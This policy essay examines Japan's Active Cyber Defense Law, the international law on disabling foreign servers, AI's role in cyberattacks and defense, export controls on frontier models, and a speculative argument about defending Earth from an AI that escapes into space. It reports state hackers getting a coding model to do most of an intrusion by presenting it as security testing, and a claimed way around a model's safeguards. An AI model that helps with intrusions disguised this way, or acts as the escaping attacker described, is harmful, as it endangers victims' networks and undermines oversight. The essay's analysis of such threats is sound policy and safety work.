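The government announced the new policy in its National Security Strategy of December 2022. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* quotes the strategy's promise of active cyber defense "for eliminating in advance the possibility of serious cyberattacks" on the state and critical infrastructure. The strategy covered attacks too small to count as an armed attack and aimed to make Japan at least as capable in this field as the leading Western countries.

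Supporters of the law cited a series of break-ins. The Record's *Japan enacts new Active Cyberdefense Law allowing for offensive cyber operations* reports that in 2020 the NSA discovered Chinese military hackers in Japan's defense networks. In 2023, news emerged that suspected Chinese hackers had broken into Japan's cybersecurity agency and might have had access for nine months. *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (Jxck, 2026), an engineer's guide to the law, adds a break-in at the space agency JAXA and a ransomware attack on the port of Nagoya, both in 2023, and a flood of hostile traffic at the end of 2024.

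The government knew about only the first of these cases when it wrote the strategy, so the others helped to pass the law but were not the source of the idea. The cases are also weak evidence that Japan needed to act abroad. In the first two, Japan failed to notice the intruders, and it could not have disabled attack servers it did not know about. At JAXA, and probably at Nagoya, the attackers came in through remote-access equipment that better maintenance might have protected.

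The government also argued that most attacks come from abroad. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), Japanese agencies recorded 686.2 billion attack-related packets (the small units in which data travel) in 2024, almost eleven times as many as in 2015. Of the attack packets observed, 99.4 percent had foreign source addresses. These numbers are less alarming than they look, because much of such traffic consists of automatic probes that ordinary defenses ignore, and a source address identifies only the last machine that sent the packet, which may be a hijacked camera.

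Allies also mattered, though perhaps less directly than critics suppose. The Americans found the 2020 intrusion before the Japanese did, which was embarrassing for Japan. The Washington Post reported that American officials then warned Japan that they might share less military data unless it secured its networks better, but this was pressure to improve protection at home. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* notes that the two countries' leaders declared in February 2025 that they would expand their cooperation in cyberspace. Japan wanted to be a more useful partner, and its new law also covers attacks on American forces' systems in Japan. This doesn't show that Washington demanded that Japan have the power to disable foreign servers.

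### From detection to neutralization

"Active Cyber Defense Law" is the common name for two acts. One deals with reporting, traffic data and oversight, and the other amends older laws, including those that govern the police and the Self-Defense Forces.

The government first has to find an attack. Designated companies in 15 sectors, such as electricity, gas, finance and telecommunications, must promptly report signs of one. An infrastructure company can also agree to let the government analyze its traffic to and from foreign addresses. The government can collect cross-border traffic without consent in two cases, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025). It may examine messages passing through Japan from one foreign country to another if it would struggle to detect the attack by other means. It may examine traffic between Japan and other countries if detecting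 a threat to Japan requires looking at communications with particular foreign machines. An independent oversight committee must approve this collection, and the law excludes traffic that stays inside Japan.

Software then filters the data and keeps only what relates to attacks, such as internet addresses, transmission times and commands sent to machines. Officials may not read what people write to each other. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation writer who testified on the bill in the Diet saw no compelling reason to think this violates Article 21. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* expresses more concern, because AI makes it easier to identify people from data about their messages.

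If the police suspect an attack and think they must act immediately to prevent serious harm, specially designated officers may enter the machine involved and neutralize the threat. When the machine is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. They also need the oversight committee's approval in advance, except in an emergency, when they can notify it afterwards. They don't need a warrant from a judge. Jxck compares this to an officer's existing power to enter a house where someone is screaming.

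Neutralizing usually means finding a malicious program and deleting or stopping it. According to the Nippon.com article *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*, officers could also use hidden marks to track stolen files, disable relay servers, or flood an attacker's server with requests until it stops working. Flooding seems the riskiest, since an attacker's server may share its connection with innocent customers.

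The prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces to work alongside the police against a sophisticated foreign attack on the government or critical infrastructure. This requires approval from the oversight committee and the National Public Safety Commission, which supervises the police, again with an exception for emergencies. In ordinary cases the police act alone, even if the server is in another country.

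The oversight committee reviews operations and reports to the Diet. The Asia Pacific Foundation doubts that the committee will be independent enough, and the Diet has no standing intelligence committee. The government of the country where the server is located has no role in approving operations.

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Reorganization of the government's cybersecurity offices |
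| April 2026 | The independent oversight committee |
| October 2026 | Reporting by infrastructure companies, and the power to enter and disable attack servers |
| November 2027 (planned) | Collection and analysis of traffic data |

The power to act abroad has therefore come into force about 13 months before the power to collect the traffic data meant to guide it. Until the police can collect that data, they will depend on what victims, security companies and allied intelligence services choose to tell them about attack servers.

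### Is disabling a foreign server lawful?

In *Cyber Briefing Series Paper 3* (2023), a UN disarmament research institute called the legal limits on Japan's peacetime operations abroad ambiguous. The law that the Diet passed two years later settles what Japanese officers may do under domestic law, but it cannot resolve what international law allows Japan to do.

Japan had already stated its view of the international rules. *National position of Japan (2021)*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia, reproduces the statement. Japan said that a state must not violate another's sovereignty through cyber operations, and that some violations are unlawful even if they don't coerce anyone. It cited an old international judgment that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory. A police officer who deletes a program from a computer abroad seems to be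 doing that. But Japan's main example was an operation that damages or disables critical infrastructure such as hospitals, so it could still argue that removing a malicious program is too minor to violate sovereignty.

Other governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates a state's sovereignty. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations, beyond the ban on coercive intervention. In 2019 France's defense ministry said that another state breaches French sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory by digital means. Germany has said that very minor effects don't violate sovereignty. Ichida (2026), in *The Reality of Japan's Active Cyber Defense*, notes that China and Russia insist on sovereignty over their domestic cyberspace. The same Japanese operation could therefore be lawful under Britain's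 view but unlawful under France's.

If the operation does violate sovereignty, Japan might defend it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. This defense is strongest when the host government is behind the attack and Japan can prove it. Japan also holds that a government must use its influence to stop attackers it supports on its territory once it receives a credible warning about them, and that if it does nothing, Japan can hold it responsible for that failure without proving that it ordered the attack.

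Neither route covers a hijacked router in a country whose government knows nothing about it, because that government has done no wrong. A state can take countermeasures only against a wrong that has already begun, whereas Japan wants to act before an attack does damage. Before taking a countermeasure, a state normally has to demand that the other side stop, although the rules allow some leeway in urgent cases.

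Necessity is a better justification when the host is innocent. International law can excuse an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided the act doesn't seriously damage another state's essential interest and the state pleading necessity didn't contribute to the danger. Japan accepts this rule for cyber operations, and its domestic law has a similar requirement of urgency and serious harm. But the excuse fails if there was another way to stop the attack, such as asking a host who would have removed the program or having a Japanese carrier block the server. Opponents could also point to flaws that the victim should have repaired long before.

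Masahiro Kurosaki of Japan's National Defense Academy concluded in a summary published by JIIA (2023) that it is hard to predict when active cyber defense would break the rules, since this depends on the circumstances and on how other countries see them. He therefore thought both defenses important to keeping the policy lawful. RealClearWire's *Japan and Cyberspace Exist in an Existential Clash* (2025) argues more boldly that striking first always violates sovereignty but can be lawful self-defense. However, self-defense requires an armed attack, and Japan wrote the law mainly for attacks below that level, so this argument does not cover most of the attacks the law was meant to address.

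Domestic critics say the law could lead to war. *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025), published by Japan Press Weekly, which is close to the Japanese Communist Party, warned that action against a foreign server "could be considered a preemptive act of war". A senior government figure lent this concern some support on the day the power took effect by comparing it to the ability to strike enemy bases, according to テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026).

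The critics' charge is too strong for the ordinary case. Few governments would treat deleting a program from a rented server as a use of force, a term they usually keep for operations whose effects resemble those of a physical attack. Sending police rather than soldiers also makes the act look more like law enforcement. The critics have a better case if the military disables a machine inside another country's armed forces, or one that turns out to run something vital. The affected country also can't tell how far the officers mean to go, as Buchanan argued about intrusions in general.

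### Could Japan manage without it?

A server in a friendly country is the easiest case, because Japan can ask that country to disable it. Attackers often prefer such servers, since traffic from the Netherlands or the United States attracts less suspicion than traffic from North Korea. In January 2021, police in eight countries worked together to take over the servers behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers around the world. Each force could act under its own country's law, so none had to violate another country's sovereignty. But the operation took about two years to prepare, and Emotet was back by November.

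Courts can move faster. In October 2020, Microsoft used an American court order and help from internet providers in other countries to disable 120 of the 128 servers behind a criminal network called Trickbot in about a week. The operators kept replacing servers and kept the network running.

Supporters of Japan's law often point to an American operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that hid its attacks behind hijacked home and office routers. Jxck describes how the US government entered the routers remotely and removed the malicious program. The operation is an awkward precedent for acting abroad, because the FBI had a court's authorization and the routers were in the United States. Far fewer countries would need to disable machines abroad if every country did this on its own territory.

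In 2019, French police found that a server in France controlled Retadup, a program that had infected more than 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. They replaced the server with their own. When infected computers contacted it for instructions, it sent them a command to disable the program. This was still action abroad, because it changed machines in many countries, but the police only had to take over a server in France.

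These methods fail where the host government is running the attack or protecting the criminals, and a request to that government might warn the attackers. The methods also fail when there isn't enough time, for example when an attacker rents a new server every week and a foreign police force needs ten days to answer a request.

Japan's procedure may also be too slow. Ichida writes that before a government can strike back, somebody must detect and report the attack, specialists must work out what happened, officials must assess the law, and politicians must decide. Judicial review, which RealClearWire complains there is no time for in cyberspace, is only one possible cause of delay. Officers also have to find a way into the attacker's machine, which can take much longer than getting permission. Ichida notes that a state that wants to counterattack quickly has to prepare its access in advance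 and keep it hidden.

The law could lead Japan to go further than it intended. If the police need to disable a server within an hour, someone must have studied it or broken into it beforehand. Japan can rely on allies for that or start doing it itself. Either way, a power meant for emergencies creates a demand for observing foreign systems without permission even when there is no emergency.

Even a quick operation has to find enough of the attacker's machines. Suppose an attacker keeps ten control servers and needs only one to continue. If officers have an 80 percent chance of disabling each server, independently of the others, they will disable all ten only about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). By contrast, disabling 80 percent of the 10,000 hijacked cameras behind a flood of traffic would remove about 80 percent of that traffic. An operation abroad may therefore be most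 useful against floods, or against a small group of servers that the attacker can't easily replace.

Defenders can also do much within Japan. A carrier or company can block a known attack server without accessing the machine, which is quick, easy to reverse, and alarms nobody. Blocking doesn't work when the attacker keeps changing addresses, relays the traffic through computers inside Japan, or sends enough traffic to clog the connection before filters can act. 日本時事新聞's *GMO「サイバー・イージス構想」発表 海外の攻撃元の遮断を提案、対策ソフト無償配布へ* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Japanese internet company GMO, itself a recent victim, proposed cutting off overseas sources of attack and said it would distribute protective software free.

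Basic security would probably prevent more harm than either blocking or disabling servers, but it requires skilled staff. *New Legislation* calls staffing the biggest obstacle to the law and cites a 2020 government estimate that Japan was short of about 190,000 cybersecurity specialists. Assigning experts to learn to break into foreign servers leaves fewer to repair Japanese ones, though the two jobs share some skills.

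Japan therefore sometimes needs to act abroad uninvited, but only when a serious attack is close, the host government won't help or can't help in time, blocking at home won't work, and Japan knows which machines to disable and how to get into them. Japan's law requires urgency and the prospect of serious harm. It would be closer to the international standard if it also required the police to show the oversight committee that neither the host country nor a measure at home could stop the attack.

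### How Switzerland limits the same power

Switzerland, which is neutral, took a similar step almost a decade before Japan. Its Intelligence Service Act, which about 65 percent of voters approved in a 2016 referendum, took effect in September 2017. If attackers use foreign computers against critical infrastructure in Switzerland, the act lets the intelligence service enter those computers to disrupt, prevent or slow access to information.

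The whole Swiss Federal Council, the seven-member cabinet, has to approve each such operation. That makes ministers from several parties responsible and a hasty decision less likely. In Japan, a specialist committee gives approval, and may have to do so after the fact. The Swiss act also lets the intelligence service enter foreign computers just to gather information, if the defense minister approves after consulting two colleagues. Japan's law grants no equivalent power for routine spying.

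Swiss neutrality conflicts with this less than one might expect, because the law of neutrality mainly forbids taking part in other countries' wars and doesn't stop a country from protecting its own power stations. The referendum gave Swiss voters a say, but the government of the country where the server is located gets none, as under Japan's law.

### Pressure to widen the law

Japan began debating an extension of its powers within weeks after they took effect. CloudGate UNO's *月間サイバー攻撃レポート 2026年11月（2026年10月の状況）* (2026), a security vendor's monthly count, lists 114 attacks that Japanese organizations disclosed in October 2026, up from an average of 30 a month over the previous six months. Of the 114, 31 began at a supplier, a cloud service or a related company. GMO asked the government to use active cyber defense on its behalf, although the law has no procedure for such requests. A company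 can report a crime to the police, who decide how to respond.

On November 6 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the responsible minister to study amendments to the law. According to 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026), she wants the national cybersecurity office to be able to see suspicious traffic to private companies as well as to government bodies. The law had provided for a review about three years after the traffic provisions take effect. Some members of the ruling camp also want the law to cover traffic that never leaves Japan, which the Diet had left out to protect the secrecy of communications.

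Japan has increased spending on both domestic defenses and operations abroad. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that the emergency package includes a stronger capability to enter hackers' servers. However, almost 60 percent of the first 10 billion yen (about $63 million) went to finding weaknesses in government systems and strengthening those systems. The police received the rest, mainly for software licenses and equipment.

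Five weeks is far too short a trial for the October attacks to show that the law failed. The attacks also don't show that Japan needs to do more abroad. Where attackers came in through a supplier, the obvious first remedy would be stricter checks on suppliers. Recorded Future expects attackers to turn increasingly to suppliers and foreign subsidiaries that have no duty to report. Jxck expects the police to keep their operations against servers secret, which may make it hard for the public to judge whether the new power works.

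## Using AI to secure networks at home, and the dependence on foreign models

Japan's police would have less reason to disable servers abroad if attackers could not get into Japanese networks. AI might help keep them out, because it can search software for flaws and repair them much faster than people can. But attackers have AI too, and nearly all the best models belong to companies in the United States and China. A country that never enters foreign networks could therefore still depend on a foreign government for its defenses.

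### What AI can now do for an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network with strong protections. The designers had planted a weak route in AISI's earlier practice networks, but this one had none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range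 to hold for a lot longer". No model had got all the way through an earlier AISI network, which was small and weakly defended, until April.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real break-in. AISI had turned off the safeguards that make the public versions of the models refuse such work. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. The network was small, lacked recent updates and had no real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

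The lack of active defenders may matter less than one would hope. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA staged test intrusions at two critical infrastructure organizations, it got deep into both, and only one detected and contained the initial break-in, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). AI models have had more modest results against real products. Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the company's hard challenges but none in the hardest group.

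Safeguards also help, but only partly. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

As attacks get cheaper, more targets become worth attacking. Suppose an attempt to break into a small firm earns a criminal $5,000 on average, counting the attempts that fail. If each attempt takes $20,000 worth of skilled work, attacking the firm loses money, so it is fairly safe. If AI can do the work for $168, or even ten times that, the firm becomes a profitable target. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that many companies have neglected security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them.

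In early November 2026, British officials had not yet seen real attacks rise to match the models' abilities. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports that attackers had cut their costs by combining hacking software with cheap, freely available models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. It adds that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

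### Finding and repairing flaws faster

If attackers are using old weaknesses, the obvious response is to remove them at home, and AI has made that much faster. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

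These numbers measure how many flaws were repaired, not how much safety improved. Many of the flaws had probably been there for years, and nobody knows how many remain. AI also helps people with little training write new software, which can introduce new flaws.

Automated repair programs usually work in a loop, in which they find an input that makes the software misbehave, propose a change to the code, then check that the problem is gone and the software still works. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, competing systems did this without human help. They found 54 planted flaws and correctly repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Today's models are much stronger. The weak point is checking that the software still works, because a repair can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover.

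Another approach is to remove whole classes of flaws. Older languages such as C let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't touch, and attackers have long exploited the resulting mistakes. Such mistakes fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, mainly because Google wrote new code in safer languages. It left most of the old code alone. AI could translate that code too, but the translation has to behave exactly like the original, including any quirks that other programs rely on.

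The most ambitious approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that Australian researchers verified in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took about 200,000 lines and years of expert work. Hardly anyone could afford to do that for ordinary software. AI can now write very long proofs that a computer checks, so the cost should fall a great deal.

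A proof still covers only what the specification says, and someone has to decide what the program should do. Nor will a proof stop an employee from giving a password to a criminal. It makes most sense to start with small components that much else depends on, such as those that check passwords or control access to a power station's equipment.

### Why slow organizations stay exposed

A security update protects only those who install it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which just 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

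Attackers can rarely use a flaw that both they and the software maker are almost certain to find, provided every customer installs the repair at once. If 68 percent of customers haven't installed it when the attackers strike, the chance of getting into a randomly chosen customer's systems is still about 68 percent, because the maker's search hardly helps customers who are slow to install repairs.

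Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If they need 30 days to work out how to exploit it, a company that updates within 14 days is safe. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, the same company is exposed for up to 13 days after each important update, and these now arrive all the time. After the AISI test, the NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

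Many organizations cannot do that yet. A hospital may be unable to restart a scanner during the day, or may use software whose maker no longer exists. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI tool crashes the victim's computers, but a defender's tool that crashes them causes the damage it was meant to prevent.

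A country can do most of the work of securing its networks within its own borders. It can pay to replace old equipment, set deadlines for updates and fine companies that ignore them, without access to anyone else's networks. But the AI that finds and repairs vulnerabilities usually runs on another country's computers.

### The June 2026 export controls

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner, anywhere in the world. The order covered Fable 5, which the public could use, and Mythos 5, a more specialized model for cybersecurity. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

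The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few known, minor flaws. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, says the complaint came from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

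The legal basis was also new. Export controls had previously applied to things such as chips, and according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

Two weeks later the government let a group of approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 18 days by the count in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), but a weaker model now took over for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging (RANE, 2026). Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organizations.

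The order took a tool away from defenders abroad without notice and did nothing to the attackers they faced. Rostoum points out that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, so a rule against that method hurts them most. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the research behind the order, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity too.

The damage was probably modest, though. The cutoff lasted only eighteen days, and Anthropic said in its own defense that other public models could find the same flaws. If so, a defender in Norway could have switched to one of them for simple work. Defenders who needed the most capable models had fewer choices, because the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A cutoff that lasted a year,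 or that began on the first day of a major attack, would be far more serious.

### Foreign defenders with early access

Some foreign organizations had already received Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 but considered too risky to release to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave selected organizations early access through Project Glasswing to let them repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

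Most of the first partners were American, and a handful were European. In mid-April Anthropic planned to add British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On June 2 it announced access for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reported that these included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* had named the country's three largest banks as the likely recipients.

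The export order came ten days later and named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order would not affect its other models, so these partners apparently kept Mythos Preview. But they had access to it because an American company had chosen them and the American government had not objected.

Anthropic says it picked partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a scarce tool. It is less comforting to a small state, because an attack could shut down the entire power grid of a country of 5 million and still affect far fewer than 100 million people.

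Small countries still benefit indirectly. Many partners maintain software used around the world, and when they fix it, a hospital in Estonia can install the same update as one in Ohio. But small countries miss out on help with software that only they use, such as their tax systems, and with mistakes in how their own networks are set up.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country that loses access to a company's model can run an open-weight one instead. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and some developers publish them so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model. No government can switch off a copy already on someone else's computers.

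In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at the time. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes a joint British and American assessment of the model's abilities. The tests measured its skill at attack, but a defender needs much the same skill to find flaws before an attacker does.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
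|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Most severe result achieved, out of 41 software vulnerabilities | 0 | About 20 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary users of those models. In July, AISI also estimated that open-weight models lagged by about four months on separate tasks and seven months on a simulated network, according to The Decoder, a news site. If the seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra around June 2027.

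Open-weight models can be very cheap to use. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Running the largest open-weight models independently costs more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

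Whether a lag of several months matters depends on the attacker. Some of the attackers the NCSC describes use cheap open models themselves, and a defender with a good open model and up-to-date software is at no great disadvantage against them. An open model is a much weaker fallback against a foreign intelligence service, which may have access to a better one.

### Does a country need its own AI?

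Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey make the fullest case that AI dependence is a security problem. They argue that defenders will increasingly need the leading models because attackers can use them. But the government of the country that produces a model can withdraw it within days. Attackers don't lose access in the same way, since they can lie about who they are or run open models with the safeguards removed. So a country can lose the best defenses while still facing strong attacks.

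They want countries to use at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to keep an open-weight model running on machines at home. They also want countries to negotiate guarantees of access, train more experts and keep spending on basic security. They don't conclude that every country should train a leading model. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for advanced AI, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion before any training. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster needs 130 to 180.

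The first step of the argument has become stronger since they wrote it. They held that AI did not yet create a way into networks with sound basic security, and took seriously the possibility that progress might level off. The AISI test makes both harder to believe. But the attacks that the NCSC describes still rely on familiar weaknesses, so for now most countries would gain more from installing updates than from having the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that spending on the basics almost certainly buys more protection than spending on training models.

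They may overstate how much a country loses when it can no longer use a leading foreign model. Software fixes made with that model reach everyone who uses the software, whether or not they can use the model. Much routine defensive work, such as sorting through alerts, doesn't need the best model. The loss is serious mainly for securing custom software and hunting skilled intruders.

Some of their remedies are also more reliable than others. Using two American suppliers gives little protection against a US government order, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed, and the only other country with leading models is China. Few Western governments would send the code that runs their power grid to a Chinese company. Running a Chinese open-weight model on a country's own machines avoids most of that problem, though the model's makers could have trained it to overlook certain flaws. The US government has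 reportedly considered restricting such models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights themselves.

Guarantees of access are harder to rely on. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS, which the United States could deny to others in a crisis. European governments built their own system, Galileo, because they could not fully trust Washington's assurances, despite decades of alliance. Any promise of AI access is likely to raise the same doubts. A promise could still help in ordinary times by requiring notice before a cutoff. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that strict controls encourage buyers to turn to other countries' products, so the United States also has a commercial reason to keep its promise.

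If a country has a tested fallback at home, a cutoff like the one in June would weaken its defenses but not remove them. Most medium-sized states could set up such a fallback, and small ones could share the cost.

### What AI companies see of attackers

AI companies also learn about attackers, because many attackers use their products. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool to break into other organizations, and judged that the group was working for the Chinese state. The attackers had presented the work to the model as security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The group targeted about 30 organizations, but only a few of the attempts succeeded.

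Anthropic found this out without entering anyone's network because the attackers sent their instructions to its computers, much as infected travelers bring a foreign virus to an American airport. The company could see an operation in progress against victims in several industries. Few governments could have done that without an intrusion like the NSA's.

AI companies publish some of what they find. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described how five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model. These reports usually describe what the attackers tried to do and say that the company has closed their accounts.

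The reports are less useful for stopping a particular attack. Anthropic published its account in November 2025, about two months after detecting the campaign, although it said it had notified affected organizations and the authorities earlier. Security researchers complained that the account gave no server addresses or other technical clues that defenders could search for. Woodward and Rogoyski add that nobody outside the company has verified the campaign's success. They want the governments of AI-producing countries to set rules for reporting such attacks, so defenders don't have to rely on what one company volunteers.

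A restrained state can read these reports without spying on anyone, but the same monitoring applies to its own officials when they use the models. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. A ministry that uses Fable 5 to check its software therefore gives an American company a record of flaws the ministry hasn't yet repaired. For its most sensitive systems, the ministry would be safer using a somewhat weaker model on its own machines.

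The companies also see only those who use their services. A developer cannot see someone who downloads its open-weight model and runs it on private hardware. The NCSC's findings suggest that some attackers already use open models. If more attackers switch to them, AI companies will have less to report. Defenders would then depend more on what victims find in their own networks, and on governments that are willing to break into the attackers' computers.

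## Defending against threats from unsettled space

Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware is hard to detect, but the hardware is in some country, and others can ask that country's government for help. No one governs the asteroids, and if machines could one day build factories and weapons there, a civilization that had chosen to stay on Earth might face an attacker with far more material and energy than it had. Numerical estimates of whether it could defend itself deserve less weight than the arguments behind them, because they depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

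### The minimum-defense argument

A short post on the forum LessWrong, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, argues that it could not, given four premises:

- Several superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) exist, and nobody has used one to rule out attacks by the others.
- The defending AIs obey people who don't settle space.
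- An attacking AI escapes into space.
- The attacker can gather enough material there to build a weapon that decides the conflict.

The weapon might be a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or a large rock steered into the planet. If all four premises hold, the defenders lose and everyone might die. The second premise could hold because the people in charge of the defending AIs might run a police force, a company or an army, and settling space could be outside their mandate.

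The post, which its author calls a quick draft, then draws a general rule that defenders must use at least enough resources to beat any weapon someone could build from the resources they leave unused. It extends the rule to knowledge, saying that defenders must invent and weaponize enough science to beat any weapon that could come from science they haven't done.

The second version doesn't require defenders to reach beyond their own territory, because the laboratories can be at home. But nobody can list the weapons that undiscovered science would allow, so the defenders would never know when they had done enough. They would also have to develop many of the weapons they feared.

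### How much would be enough?

The rule about resources also seems to have no end, since there is always something outside a civilization's territory. A civilization that took over the whole solar system would next have to worry about the nearest stars, much as Balfour found that the gateways to India kept getting further away.

But a defender doesn't need to control everything within reach to be safe. Suppose defense has an advantage of *r*:1, meaning that one unit of resources used for defense holds off *r* units used for attack. A defender with a fraction *f* of the resources within reach is then safe if *rf* is at least 1 − *f*, or equivalently if *f* is at least 1/(1 + *r*). Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, guesses that the advantage between two civilizations around different stars is about 5:1 and could be as high as 20:1. The defender would need a sixth of the resources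 at 5:1 and about a twentieth at 20:1. As better engines bring more stars within reach, the same share amounts to more territory.

The calculation is also too pessimistic, because it assumes that a single attacker gathers everything the defender leaves and that distance doesn't weaken the attack.

Even so, defending from Earth alone looks hopeless by this measure. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, puts the Sun's total output at about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Defenders living on that sunlight would need an advantage of roughly a billion to one against an attacker who had captured the rest. If the attacker finishes building, the LessWrong post is right, so the defenders' hope is to stop it before then.

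### Watching instead of settling

A reader of the post replied that large structures in space are easy to destroy. Tiny pieces of debris can wreck a satellite, and a giant laser would probably need a thin, very wide structure to focus its beam. An AI on Earth might destroy that structure with a projectile that cost far less than the laser. The reader expected Earth to have the advantage at first but lose it as the attacker's energy supply grew beyond what is possible on a planet.

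The author mostly agreed, but answered that one could make the same argument about an AI further out. This answer is weaker than it looks, because an attacker further out has less sunlight (about 27 times less at Jupiter's distance than at Earth's) and will need longer to build unless it has another source of power. That gives the defenders more time to find it. They don't have to own every asteroid if they can find and destroy a dangerous factory while it is still small.

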